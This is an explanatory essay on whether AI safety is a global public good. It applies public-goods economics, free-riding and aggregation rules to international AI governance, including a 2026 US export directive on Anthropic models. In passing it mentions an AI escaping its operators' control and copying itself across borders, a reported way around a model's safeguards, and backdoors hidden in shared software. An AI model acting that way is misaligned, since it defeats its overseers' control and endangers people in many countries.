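# AI safety as a global public good: provision by one state or by several governments

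## Public goods, governments and AI safety

In economics, a public good is something that many people can use at once without leaving less for one another, and that nobody can practicably withhold from those who have not paid. Examples include local street lighting and national defence. Economists call a public good global when its benefits reach most of the world's countries. Some researchers now count artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the work of keeping AI from causing serious harm, as a global public good. If they are right, a long-standing result in economics implies that countries acting separately will supply too little of it.

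### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, as when one fleet's cod catch leaves fewer fish for other fleets. A good is excludable if its supplier can, at reasonable cost, prevent people who have not paid from using it. Economists use these two properties to sort goods into four types, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives international examples of each.

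| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: an oil reserve that crosses a border | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| Non-rival | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

Where a good falls in the table can depend on its supplier. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), the Yale economist William Nordhaus treats GPS signals as a public good, because one hiker's use of them takes nothing from other users. The table lists satellite networks as a club good, but both descriptions can be correct, because an operator can broadcast openly or encrypt the signal and sell the key. Suppliers had no such choice with the eradication of smallpox, another of Nordhaus's examples, because no government could exclude another country from the benefit once the disease was gone.

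### Samuelson's condition

The modern theory of public goods dates from a 1954 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson. Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*, notes that the paper concerned what Samuelson called "collective consumption goods". Samuelson focused on joint use. The economist Richard Musgrave later did much to add non-excludability to the textbook definition.

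Samuelson asked how much of such a good a society should supply. With bread the matter is simple, because each buyer weighs the benefit of one more loaf against its price. One more unit of a public good serves everybody at the same time, so the right comparison is between its cost and the benefits to all of them added together. Samuelson's condition is to go on supplying the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits (MB, the value to each of one more unit) equals the marginal cost (MC, the cost of producing that unit):

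MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

As long as the combined benefit of another unit exceeds its cost, the people who gain from it could share the cost and still come out ahead. A member who acts alone counts only their own benefit, so they stop buying much earlier or never start. The undersupply is the difference between the two stopping points.

Within a country, a government can close the gap by taxing everyone and buying the good. No institution has that power over countries. Nordhaus (2015) called this the Westphalian dilemma, after the 1648 treaty that he takes as the origin of the system of sovereign states. Under international law as it has developed since, a state takes on obligations only by consent, and even a very large majority of other states cannot compel it. When the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, no world legislature existed to stop it. States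 do reach agreements voluntarily, and Nordhaus counts more than 200,000 treaties and actions on the United Nations register.

### Ten countries

Suppose that ten countries can each contribute to some shared protection, such as safety research that everyone may read. A contribution costs the country that makes it 10 and yields 3 to every country, the contributor included. A government that contributes therefore gets back 3 of its 10 from its own effort, a loss of 7. The other nine governments can do nothing to change that:

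| Number of other countries that contribute | Net gain from contributing | Net gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 |

In every row, a government is better off by 7 if it stays out. A government that considers only its own country's gain therefore stays out, and if all ten do so, each ends with nothing. If all ten contributed, each would pay 10 and receive 30, a net gain of 20. Samuelson's condition also implies that all ten should contribute, since each contribution costs 10 and creates benefits of 30 across the world. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever a contribution costs more than the contributor gets back from it but less than everyone together gets.

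The country that collects 27 while the other nine pay is free-riding, which means enjoying a good that others supply without contributing to it. The standard account is the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which disputed the common assumption that people who share an interest will organise to pursue it. Olson argued that in a large group, each member's contribution barely changes the total and brings that member only a sliver of the benefit, so members hold back unless someone compels them or offers a separate reward for taking part. David Hume had made the point in 1739, in a passage that Nordhaus quotes in Issues in Science and Technology. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each knows the project will fail without him, but a thousand cannot because each tries to leave the work to the rest.

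Olson allowed for an exception he called the privileged group, in which some member gains so much from the good that it will supply it whatever the others do. If one of the ten countries gained 12 from each contribution instead of 3, it would contribute unprompted and gain 2, and the other nine would receive 3 each without contributing. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might approach AI safety in this way. This would solve only part of the problem, because the other nine countries would still not contribute, and the world would get one contribution when ten would be better.

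Free-riding also differs from racing, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains. A free-rider saves money by leaving safety to others, while a racer cuts back on safety because precautions take time that a rival may use to get ahead. An offer to share the cost may persuade a free-rider to contribute, but it does little to reassure a government that fears coming second.

The ten-country example assumes that the countries are the same size, that they choose their contributions only once, and that those contributions add together. Changing any of these assumptions can change the answer.

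### What AI safety means

The term "AI safety" has no settled scope. Blomquist and colleagues include biased decisions and privacy violations along with longer-term dangers. The argument for treating safety as an international matter rests mostly on harms large enough to cross borders, which take three main forms. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a system running part of a power grid fails. Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues ends its operators did not choose and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a capable system to do such harm, for example by building a weapon of mass destruction or attacking essential infrastructure. AI safety in this sense means anything that lowers the chance of such events, from technical research to inspection and law.

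Much of the worry is about very capable systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, although researchers disagree about how to test for it. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses human ability in almost every field.

Control over any such system depends heavily on its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, given enough computing power. Weights are non-rival because a thief who copies them leaves the owner's copy intact. They are excludable only while the owner keeps them secret. Once someone posts them on the internet, nobody can reliably remove every copy.

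### Firms, governments and three possible providers

Private companies build most of the leading systems, and the prospect of sales has attracted the very large sums needed to train and run them. Firms have some reasons to be careful, since an unsafe product can lose them customers and bring lawsuits. But as Blomquist and colleagues point out, a firm bears the cost of its safety measures and cannot capture most of the benefit. A company that delays a release by six months to test for dangerous behaviour loses six months of sales. If the tests avert a disaster, most of the people who benefit will not be its customers.

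This is the usual economic case for government. A state can tax, fund research, license developers and order tests, and it can do so for every firm in its territory, so that no careful firm loses ground to a careless domestic competitor. Governments also have a self-interested motive, because they regard AI as a source of military and economic strength. Blomquist and colleagues observe that a national security framing can bring attention and money to safety, but may also narrow the range of risks that officials consider and complicate work with other countries. Domestic regulation solves the problem only among domestic firms, and the arithmetic of the ten-country example still applies between governments.

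One state, a group of states or all states could provide AI safety. Under single-state provision, one government decides on safety and supplies it through a national project, regulation or research. A group of states may cooperate loosely or set up a multi-government arrangement, in which several governments hold binding decision rights over AI safety or AI development. Most existing cooperation is loose. For example, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which held its launch meeting in San Francisco that November, joined offices from nine countries and the European Commission. The members described themselves as technical organisations. The founders included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, but not China.

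Proposals for provision by all states usually rely on the United Nations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI take on a guiding and coordinating role. It argues that cooperation is "the most rational choice" because no country can address global challenges alone. That conclusion doesn't follow in the ten-country example, where cooperation is best for the group but each country does better by staying out. It would follow if governments could sign an agreement that took effect only when all ten had joined and that none could then break, but the Westphalian dilemma makes such an agreement hard to get.

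### How the idea reached AI

*Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, was an early application of the concept to AI. It discusses safe superintelligence that serves humanity as a whole. The phrase "global public good" spread in 2024. That July, a group of Chinese authors released the report *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

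A more prominent endorsement followed in September 2024, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, likens the series to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 on. The third IDAIS meeting ran from 6 to 8 September in Venice. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao as participants. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Governance scholars also took part, and former heads of state joined towards the end.

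The meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Its signatories warned that loss of human control or malicious use of advanced AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and they concluded that the global nature of these risks makes it necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". They made three proposals:

- Emergency preparedness. Each state would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on minimum measures, such as the registration of models and "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response.
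- Safety assurance. A developer whose model exceeds a set level of capability would have to present a safety case before deployment, meaning a quantitative argument, open to independent audit, that the system is safe. Monitoring would continue afterwards.
- Independent research. Global funds would pay for work on safety and on verification, so that one state could check what a developer, or another state, claims about its systems.

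Two versions of the text differ on how large those funds should grow. The target is "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development in the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, and a third of that spending in the version Gardels printed.

The signatories moved from global risks to a global public good without arguing that AI safety is non-rival or non-excludable. That step needs an argument, because a danger can reach every country while a supplier can still sell or withhold protection from it. They were more concrete about enforcement, suggesting that states make access to their markets conditional on compliance with global standards. Market access is excludable, so governments would be using a benefit they can withhold to secure one that they supposedly cannot.

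That same month, the 21 researchers and policy specialists behind the Manhattan Declaration applied the phrase to AI and to the scientific understanding of AI, and a UN advisory body applied it to pooled scientific knowledge. Policy papers from 2025 on have examined the idea more closely, and the Oxford Martin paper by Blomquist and colleagues was among the first.

Scientists and governments have supplied some of this knowledge jointly. More than 90 experts worked on the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which anyone may read. A companion document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), makes a more modest argument for cooperation than the Venice one. It argues that some safety research gives its owner very little competitive advantage, so rivals can share it, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. In the ten-country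 example, this would mean that the cost of some contributions is nearer 2 than 10. At a cost of 2, every country would gain 1 from its own contribution and would make it without a treaty. Scientists still have to urge governments to collaborate, which suggests that the true cost is often higher, or that governments believe it is.

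## Whether AI safety is non-excludable and non-rival across borders

The scientists who met in Venice called AI safety a global public good without showing that it has the two properties that define one. A short argument can fill the gap:

1. Severe AI harms cross borders.
2. A measure that prevents such a harm protects every country, including those that did not pay for it.
3. Protecting one more country costs nothing extra.
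4. AI safety is therefore non-excludable and non-rival across most of the world, which makes it a global public good.

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) gave a brief version of this argument in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. They mainly proposed a national trust that would collect training data from the internet and license it to AI companies for a share of revenue. They also claimed that the safety of AI systems is a public good, because people benefit from a system's safe operation without paying for it and any number of people can benefit. They considered a system safe if people can steer it and it inhibits clear misuse, such as political violence. They discussed the general public but not countries, so the claim that safety is a public good across borders needs its own support.

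The argument that AI safety is non-excludable and non-rival across borders is strong if "AI safety" means being spared a catastrophe, but much weaker if it means the research, systems, institutions and money that go into preventing one.

### How far the harm travels

Some disasters caused by AI could cross borders. A pathogen that a terrorist designed with an AI model could spread abroad whatever one government did. An AI system that escaped its operators' control might copy itself to computers in other countries. Blomquist and colleagues compare unsafe AI development to disease, which starts in one place and can become a danger everywhere. But a failure in the software that runs one country's power grid would mostly affect that grid.

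An event in June 2026 illustrates the misuse route. According to a statement by the American company Anthropic, published by MLex (2026), the US government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic offered the model worldwide, so a criminal in any country with access could have exploited a flaw in its safeguards. This is evidence that a route for harm exists, but it does not show that anyone used it to cause a catastrophe. The case for the first premise still rests largely on reasoning about such routes and on the comparison with disease.

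Many AI harms are confined to one country. If a benefits office uses a biased system to sort claims, it wrongs that country's claimants. Blomquist and colleagues accept that many immediate problems appear locally, but reply that international protection has often grown out of local protection. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to safety reforms in the United States before it contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety followed a similar path.

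A small calculation shows how much this reply can do. Suppose that an accident would cost each country it reaches 1,000. A safety measure in country A, costing A 15 a year, lowers the yearly chance of an accident there from 2% to 1%. On average the measure saves A 10 a year. Its value to nine other countries depends on how likely an accident in A is to reach each of them:

| Chance of reaching each other country | Yearly saving for A | Yearly saving for the other nine | Total |
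|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 100% | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If accidents never spread, the measure isn't worth its cost to anyone. If they have a 10% chance of spreading, the ten countries together gain more than the 15 it costs, but A would lose 5 a year by paying for it alone. A modest chance that harms will spread globally is therefore enough to cause undersupply.

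If the measure cost 8, A would adopt it for its own benefit, and its neighbours would get whatever protection it gave them. Nuclear and aviation safety began this way. States acting in their own interest will adopt precautions whose domestic benefits exceed their cost, but not expensive ones that mainly benefit people abroad.

### Whom a measure protects

A government can reduce a danger at its source or shield its own people from it, and only measures that work at the source are non-excludable across borders. If a developer removes a model's ability to help with pathogen design, every country that an outbreak might have reached is safer, and the developer cannot exclude any of them. If a country hardens its own power grid against AI-assisted attacks, it protects only that grid, and attackers may turn to a neighbour with weaker defences. Vaccines fall between the two, since a supplier could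 protect every country with them but can also refuse to sell.

Source measures can also push a danger to other countries. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their activities to countries with lighter rules. A strict law might then make its own country's firms safer but do little for safety worldwide. How much one lax country matters depends on whether the level of protection is determined by the best effort or the weakest one.

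A system can also be safe for its owner and dangerous to everyone else. An autonomous weapon that never malfunctions and always obeys its commanders is safe in one ordinary sense of the word, but it endangers the people it targets. Similarly, national defence is a public good for a country's own citizens, but neighbouring countries may regard it as a threat.

The natural reply is to define safety by its results, as a lower chance of serious harm to anyone, rather than as a property of the machine. Chan and colleagues partly do this by requiring safe systems to inhibit misuse as well as obey. But governments would then have to agree on what counts as misuse, and each tends to see its own weapons as deterrents. They should agree more easily on accidents and loss of control, because a system's owner wants to avoid those too.

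### Five things that people call AI safety

The third premise, that protecting one more country costs nothing extra, is true of the absence of a disaster. It is plainly false of an inspector, who cannot spend the same week in two countries' data centres. Much of the disagreement over whether AI safety is a public good comes from using one name for at least five things:

| What "AI safety" may refer to | Example | Rival? | Excludable? | Closest type |
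|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of catastrophe | No pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen | No | No | Public good |
| Safety knowledge | A published way to test for dangerous abilities | No | Only while secret | Public good once published, club good before |
| Access to safe systems | An account with a well-safeguarded model | Slightly, since servers have limits | Yes | Club good |
| Evaluation and governance capacity | A national testing institute | Its manuals no, its staff yes | Partly | Mixed |
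| Inputs | Chips, researchers, money | Yes | Yes | Private good |

Avoiding a catastrophe comes closest to a pure public good. It is non-rival because protecting one country does not make another less safe, and non-excludable because whoever prevents the catastrophe cannot withhold the benefit from any particular country. However, a country that the catastrophe would never have affected gains little from its prevention.

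Published knowledge about AI safety is close to non-rival and non-excludable. A thousand laboratories can use the same testing method, and whoever posted it online cannot take it back. But using it requires people who understand it, so countries without specialists benefit less from an open paper.

Only some parts of evaluation capacity, the ability to test what AI systems can do and how they behave, are easy to copy. The UK AI Safety Institute's testing software, *Inspect*, is one of them, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used it in a pilot exercise along with a Singaporean tool called *Moonshot*. But the engineers who interpret the results can work on only one problem at a time. In governance, too, any country can copy a rule for reporting AI incidents, but it has to hire its own officials to read the reports.

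A March 2025 paper by Blomquist and colleagues contains the fullest treatment of these distinctions. It recommends no particular policy and ends with a research agenda. Blomquist and colleagues sort the goods into three layers: technical (safe systems and the tools for checking them), knowledge (scientific understanding) and institutional (rules and the ability to apply them). They describe computing equipment, research funding and specialised talent as both rival and excludable. In their view, the core good can still be public, because a tool can be private property while the safety it produces reaches everyone. Street lighting is similar, since the lamps and electricity are private goods but everyone on the street benefits from the light.

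The authors also tabulate seven ways of framing AI as a source of global public goods. Four correspond to the statements that scientists and officials issued in 2024:

- technical safety, from the Venice statement
- scientific understanding, from the Manhattan Declaration
- governance capabilities, from the Shanghai report
- development infrastructure, such as training and technical resources, from the UN advisory body

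Participants in a workshop in December 2024 added human agency, a shared stock of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve humanity's interests.

The table lists features of non-rivalry and non-excludability for each of the seven, but some entries do not establish those properties. Under technical safety, it lists standards that "can be shared globally". People can also withhold a standard that they can share, so the entry shows only that openness is possible, which is weaker than non-excludability. The entry for development infrastructure, that basic AI capabilities are available to all, is a goal, and the paper elsewhere describes compute as excludable. The table is more useful as a list of things that various groups would like to make public than as proof that those things already are.

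This matters for policy because different goods need different remedies. Preventing a catastrophe automatically benefits other countries, but someone has to pay for it. Suppliers have a strong reason to provide access to safe systems because customers pay for it, so the concern there is which countries are left out.

### Exclusion in practice: June 2026

In June 2026, the US government tried to exclude foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend all access to them by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The directive cited national security without giving details. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After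 Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it.

Officials had aimed the order at foreigners, but Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, because it saw no other way to ensure compliance. Its other models stayed available. The company objected that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (LBC, 2026). According to the Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, said the shutdown had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. He pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

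The controls lasted 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Anthropic then began restoring Fable 5 worldwide. According to MLex, Mythos 5 became available again to US organisations, and Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government on wider access, including for partners abroad. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI, another US developer, to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

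One government could therefore deny the whole world a leading AI system within hours. It could not do so selectively, at least not at such short notice, so American users lost access too. Exclusion worked only because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. If it had published the weights, foreign users could have kept running their own copies.

The episode also shows why access and protection need separate treatment. If Fable 5's safeguards had a dangerous flaw, the shutdown made people in both Britain and the United States safer, while British firms lost the use of the model. The government would then have supplied a public good by withdrawing a club good. It is uncertain whether the shutdown made anyone safer. According to am.ee, Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only minor, known flaws.

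Countries that import their AI have the most reason to worry about this. Blomquist and colleagues expect developing countries to fear that safety rules will slow their access to useful systems, just as they feared in climate negotiations that emissions limits would hold back their industries. Those negotiations produced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries accept heavier duties. If a government is told that AI safety is a good for all humanity, and its citizens then lose access to AI systems on security grounds, it may reasonably ask which of the five goods was meant.

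### Knowledge that states keep to themselves

Safety knowledge is non-rival, because one developer's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's, but it is excludable, because its discoverer can keep it secret. Suppose that ten countries each have one AI developer, that each developer causes one serious accident a century, and that one of them invents a technique that halves the rate. If only the inventor uses it, the world total falls from 10 accidents a century to 9.5. If every developer uses it, the total falls to 5. Secrecy therefore loses nine-tenths of the possible benefit, though foreigners still get some protection because the inventor has fewer accidents that could reach them.

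Blomquist and colleagues reply that secrecy in AI tends not to last. Patents and similar protections may restrict a method for a while, but AI researchers have usually published their papers and code openly, and good methods spread. Collaboration between rivals is some evidence of this. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that from 2017 on, American researchers' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers were in China, ahead of those in Britain, though most American work in the field had no foreign co-author.

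Habits of openness can change once governments take an interest. Bucknall and colleagues note that precautions that seem sufficient while officials consider a technology harmless may not remain so, giving nuclear research as an example.

States have a particular reason to withhold AI safety research, since some of it also makes systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". In training on human feedback, for example, people rank a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Chan and colleagues wanted to publish such rankings for everyone to use, because they make models less harmful and companies are tempted to let others pay to collect them. But Bucknall and colleagues cite the same technique as improving both performance and safety. A rival that downloaded the rankings would therefore get a more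 capable model as well as a safer one.

In the previous section's ten-country example, a contribution cost 10 and brought its contributor 3. Suppose that a country has already finished the research, so that publishing it costs almost nothing, and that it would still gain 3 from the greater safety of other countries' systems. It should publish unless it expects to lose more than 3 from its rivals' improved capabilities. A government could easily expect a larger loss from publishing research that leads to better weapons or products. It would then keep the work secret, even if a fund repaid its research costs.

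Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks that a state runs when it works on AI safety with a rival:

- The research may advance the most capable systems in the world, including in dangerous directions.
- The rival may gain more from it than the state that was ahead.
- Joint work may reveal secrets about other strategic technology. Researchers cannot estimate what an AI-assisted attack would do to a country's digital infrastructure without knowing a good deal about that infrastructure.
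- A partner may use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then weigh these risks in four areas of research and judge two of them easier to share. One is verification, which means checking claims about an AI system or the hardware behind it. A method that confirms how much computing power a developer used in training reveals little about how to build a better model. But inspectors might learn about weaknesses in a data centre's equipment, or a partner might build a way to fake compliance into the tools. The paper suggests developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

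The other is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. The parties mostly write down what they all already know, so there is little to leak. The main danger is political, because states and companies have used standard-setting to favour their own industries.

The paper considers shared infrastructure and joint evaluations harder areas for cooperation. Computing power that a partner obtains for safety experiments can also train a harmful system. Evaluators need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and those techniques can improve the model itself. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" began as a simple prompt that raised scores on many tasks, and developers later built it into the instructions for some reasoning models. The paper does not conclude that rivals should avoid these areas. It ranks areas by the risk of sharing and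 does not assess how much good cooperation in each would do.

Blomquist and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think states can separate incident-response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content from capability research. They do not think states can cleanly separate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or work on reliability. They add that some actors may describe ordinary capability gains as safety work, a practice known as "safety-washing".

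The evaluations that rivals can most easily share are the ones with the weakest international case for sharing. Bucknall and colleagues find that rivals can test together for false or biased content without revealing much, while tests for cyberattack or weapons skills involve secrets. But false or biased content is often a domestic matter, and weapons skills are the ones that could hurt other countries. Verification is a partial exception, since rivals could use it to check each other's compliance with limits on the most dangerous work.

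Rivals have shared sensitive safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from avoiding an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods that meet both conditions are good candidates for sharing, but methods that are part of how a system is trained will often fail the second condition.

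### AI as a global commons

Creutzig and co-authors classify AI differently, arguing that the world should govern it as a global commons, with coordinated action on its social, planetary and safety effects. They call for regulating data, energy and computing power, and for limits on agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some independence.

Economists define a commons as both rival and non-excludable, like a fishery. AI models do not fit this definition because one person's use of a copy does not leave less for others. Chips and electricity do not fit it either, because their owners can refuse to sell them. However, people often use "commons" more loosely to mean something that belongs to everyone and needs joint management, and this use does not imply rivalry.

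The strict meaning fits some of AI's effects. Chan and colleagues worry about the digital commons, their term for the knowledge and culture that people have put online. AI companies train their models on it. The models then fill it with text of doubtful quality and answer questions that used to send readers to the original websites, which lose advertising income. Heavy use by AI companies can therefore leave a poorer resource for everyone else.

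The amount of catastrophic risk that governments will accept can also be used up, like the fish in a shared fishery. Suppose governments were willing to accept a 1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, and each leading developer added 0.2 percentage points. Five developers would use up the whole allowance. A sixth could still start work, because nobody owns the allowance or can charge for using it, and every country would then face more risk than it had accepted.

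What governments would do depends on whether they treat AI safety as a public good or a commons. The usual remedy for a neglected public good is to pay for more of it, but a fund for safety research would not by itself keep more developers from entering. The usual remedy for an overused commons is to limit its use, as fishing quotas do. Here that would mean capping the number of developers, which would not produce any research.

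## When one state's effort is enough and when it is not

In the ten-country example, contributions were added together, so every country's effort counted equally. Many public goods work differently. One country can protect the whole planet by deflecting an asteroid, but a disease can remain a threat to everyone if a single country fails to control it. Economists use the term "aggregation rule" for how contributions combine to produce the amount supplied. This rule strongly affects whether one state can supply a good alone.

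### Sum, maximum and minimum

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what each party provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two alternatives. The supply of a best-shot good depends on the single largest effort, and the supply of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest. Suppose that three states make efforts x₁, x₂ and x₃ of 8, 3 and 1, and that X is the amount supplied:

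| Rule | Formula | Supply | Whose extra unit raises supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 12 | Any state's |
| Maximum (best-shot) | X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 8 | Only the first state's |
| Minimum (weakest-link) | X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 1 | Only the third state's |

Suppose three states put 8, 3 and 1 units of effort into AI safety. Under the maximum rule, where only the largest effort counts, the second state could raise its effort from 3 to 8 and add nothing. Under the minimum rule, where only the smallest effort counts, 7 of the first state's 8 units are wasted. If the three states divided the same 12 units equally, the minimum would rise from 1 to 4, so the first state may do more good by helping the third than by working harder itself.

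Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. The city's safety depends on the sum of the builders' efforts when their total labour determines the strength of a single wall, on the minimum when attackers can climb over the lowest point, and on the maximum when the city has several walls and only the highest one counts.

Many goods fall between those that depend only on the smallest effort and those that depend only on the largest. Cornes (2007) treats these two as extreme cases of "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods. With a weaker-link good, the smallest effort counts most but the others still count. Suppose three countries have yearly chances of 40%, 10% and 10% of causing an accident that would harm all of them. If the accidents are independent, the chance of a year without one is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 48.6%. Cutting the riskiest country's chance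 by five percentage points raises that figure by about four points, while the same cut in a safer country raises it by just under three.

### Barrett's five kinds

The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods into five kinds in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Three follow the rules above, and he added mutual restraint, which countries supply by refraining from some action, and coordination, which they supply by all doing the same thing. AI Impacts (2016) reproduced his table, which this version shortens:

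| Kind | Barrett's examples | Do states need to share costs? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Yes, if they supply it together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Sometimes | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes, with rich countries helping poorer ones | Yes |
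| Mutual restraint | Not using nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Standards for time and for oil tankers | No | No, once enough states take part |

Coordination is the easiest to sustain because each country wants to do what the others do. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett gives the example of Gibraltar, which began driving on the right in 1929 to reduce accidents involving traffic from Spain. Gibraltar did not need a treaty to compel the change. Mutual restraint costs little or nothing to supply, but each state may be tempted to do what is forbidden while the others hold back.

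Whether a state has reason to act alone depends on the costs and benefits as well as the kind of good. Barrett cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the United States would gain 65 times its costs if it alone made the Montreal Protocol's cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. It would gain more if others joined, but it had ample reason to start, even though protecting the ozone layer depends on total emissions, which suggests a severe free-riding problem.

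Smallpox shows how the same considerations apply to a weakest-link good. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* notes that the disease would still exist if health workers had failed to isolate that patient and vaccinate his contacts. The last government to eliminate the disease brings about eradication and can then stop paying for vaccination. If that saving exceeds the cost of elimination, the last country will eliminate the disease willingly. If not, it is tempted not to act, as in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the world would gain from eradication.

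Barrett places smallpox in the easier category. Eradication cost about $100 million in international assistance over roughly ten years and was worth about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, some poor countries could not afford the work, and voluntary contributions from abroad were small.

### When one state pays alone

Suppose an asteroid defence costs 10 and is worth 15, 6 and 4 to three states. The first state gains 5 even if it pays the full cost, so the three states are a privileged group in Olson's sense. The other two gain 6 and 4 without paying.

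Now lower the first state's benefit from 15 to 8. Paying alone would lose it 2, and the other two would lose more, so no state acts alone. The defence is still worth 18 to the three together and costs only 10. If they paid 5, 3 and 2, they would gain 3, 3 and 2. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett writes the two conditions as follows, where C is the cost, B₁ is the largest benefit to any one country and N is the number of countries:

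- One country has reason to pay alone if B₁ > C.
- The countries need to share the cost if B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ > C > B₁, with n = N.

Polio vaccines met the first condition. Americans funded and developed them for use at home, and other countries then used them too. Vaccines for tropical diseases often do not meet it, because the countries that could most easily pay for the research suffer least from the diseases. Barrett thinks states will probably share the cost of a single large project when the second condition holds, and cites the particle physics laboratory CERN, which European states founded under a 1953 treaty.

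The defence may also go unsupplied when more than one state would be willing to pay for it. If it costs 10 and two states each value it at 15, either would gain 5 by paying but 15 if the other paid, so both may wait. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, objects that best-effort goods tend to be undersupplied without coordination, because leaders would rather leave the cost to other countries that can afford it.

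Hirshleifer's results seem to contradict Barrett's optimism more directly. Hirshleifer found that undersupply tends to be worse for best-shot goods than for goods whose supply is the sum of all contributions, and milder for weakest-link goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the related prediction that free-riding would be greatest under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule. Its experiments, in which participants contributed in sequence, strongly confirmed the prediction.

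A best-shot good can be the kind of public good most likely to be supplied and still fall well short of what the world needs. Barrett mainly asks whether a country will build the asteroid defence at all, while Hirshleifer asks how the amount supplied compares with the amount that would be best for everyone. In the first version of the example, suppose that a backup system would cost another 8 and be worth 6, 3 and 2 to the three states. The first state would build the basic defence but not the backup, although the backup is worth 11 to the group.

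### The minimum-effort game

A weakest-link good poses a different problem, which economists study with the minimum-effort game. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tests AI agents on a version in which ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10. Each player receives twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort.

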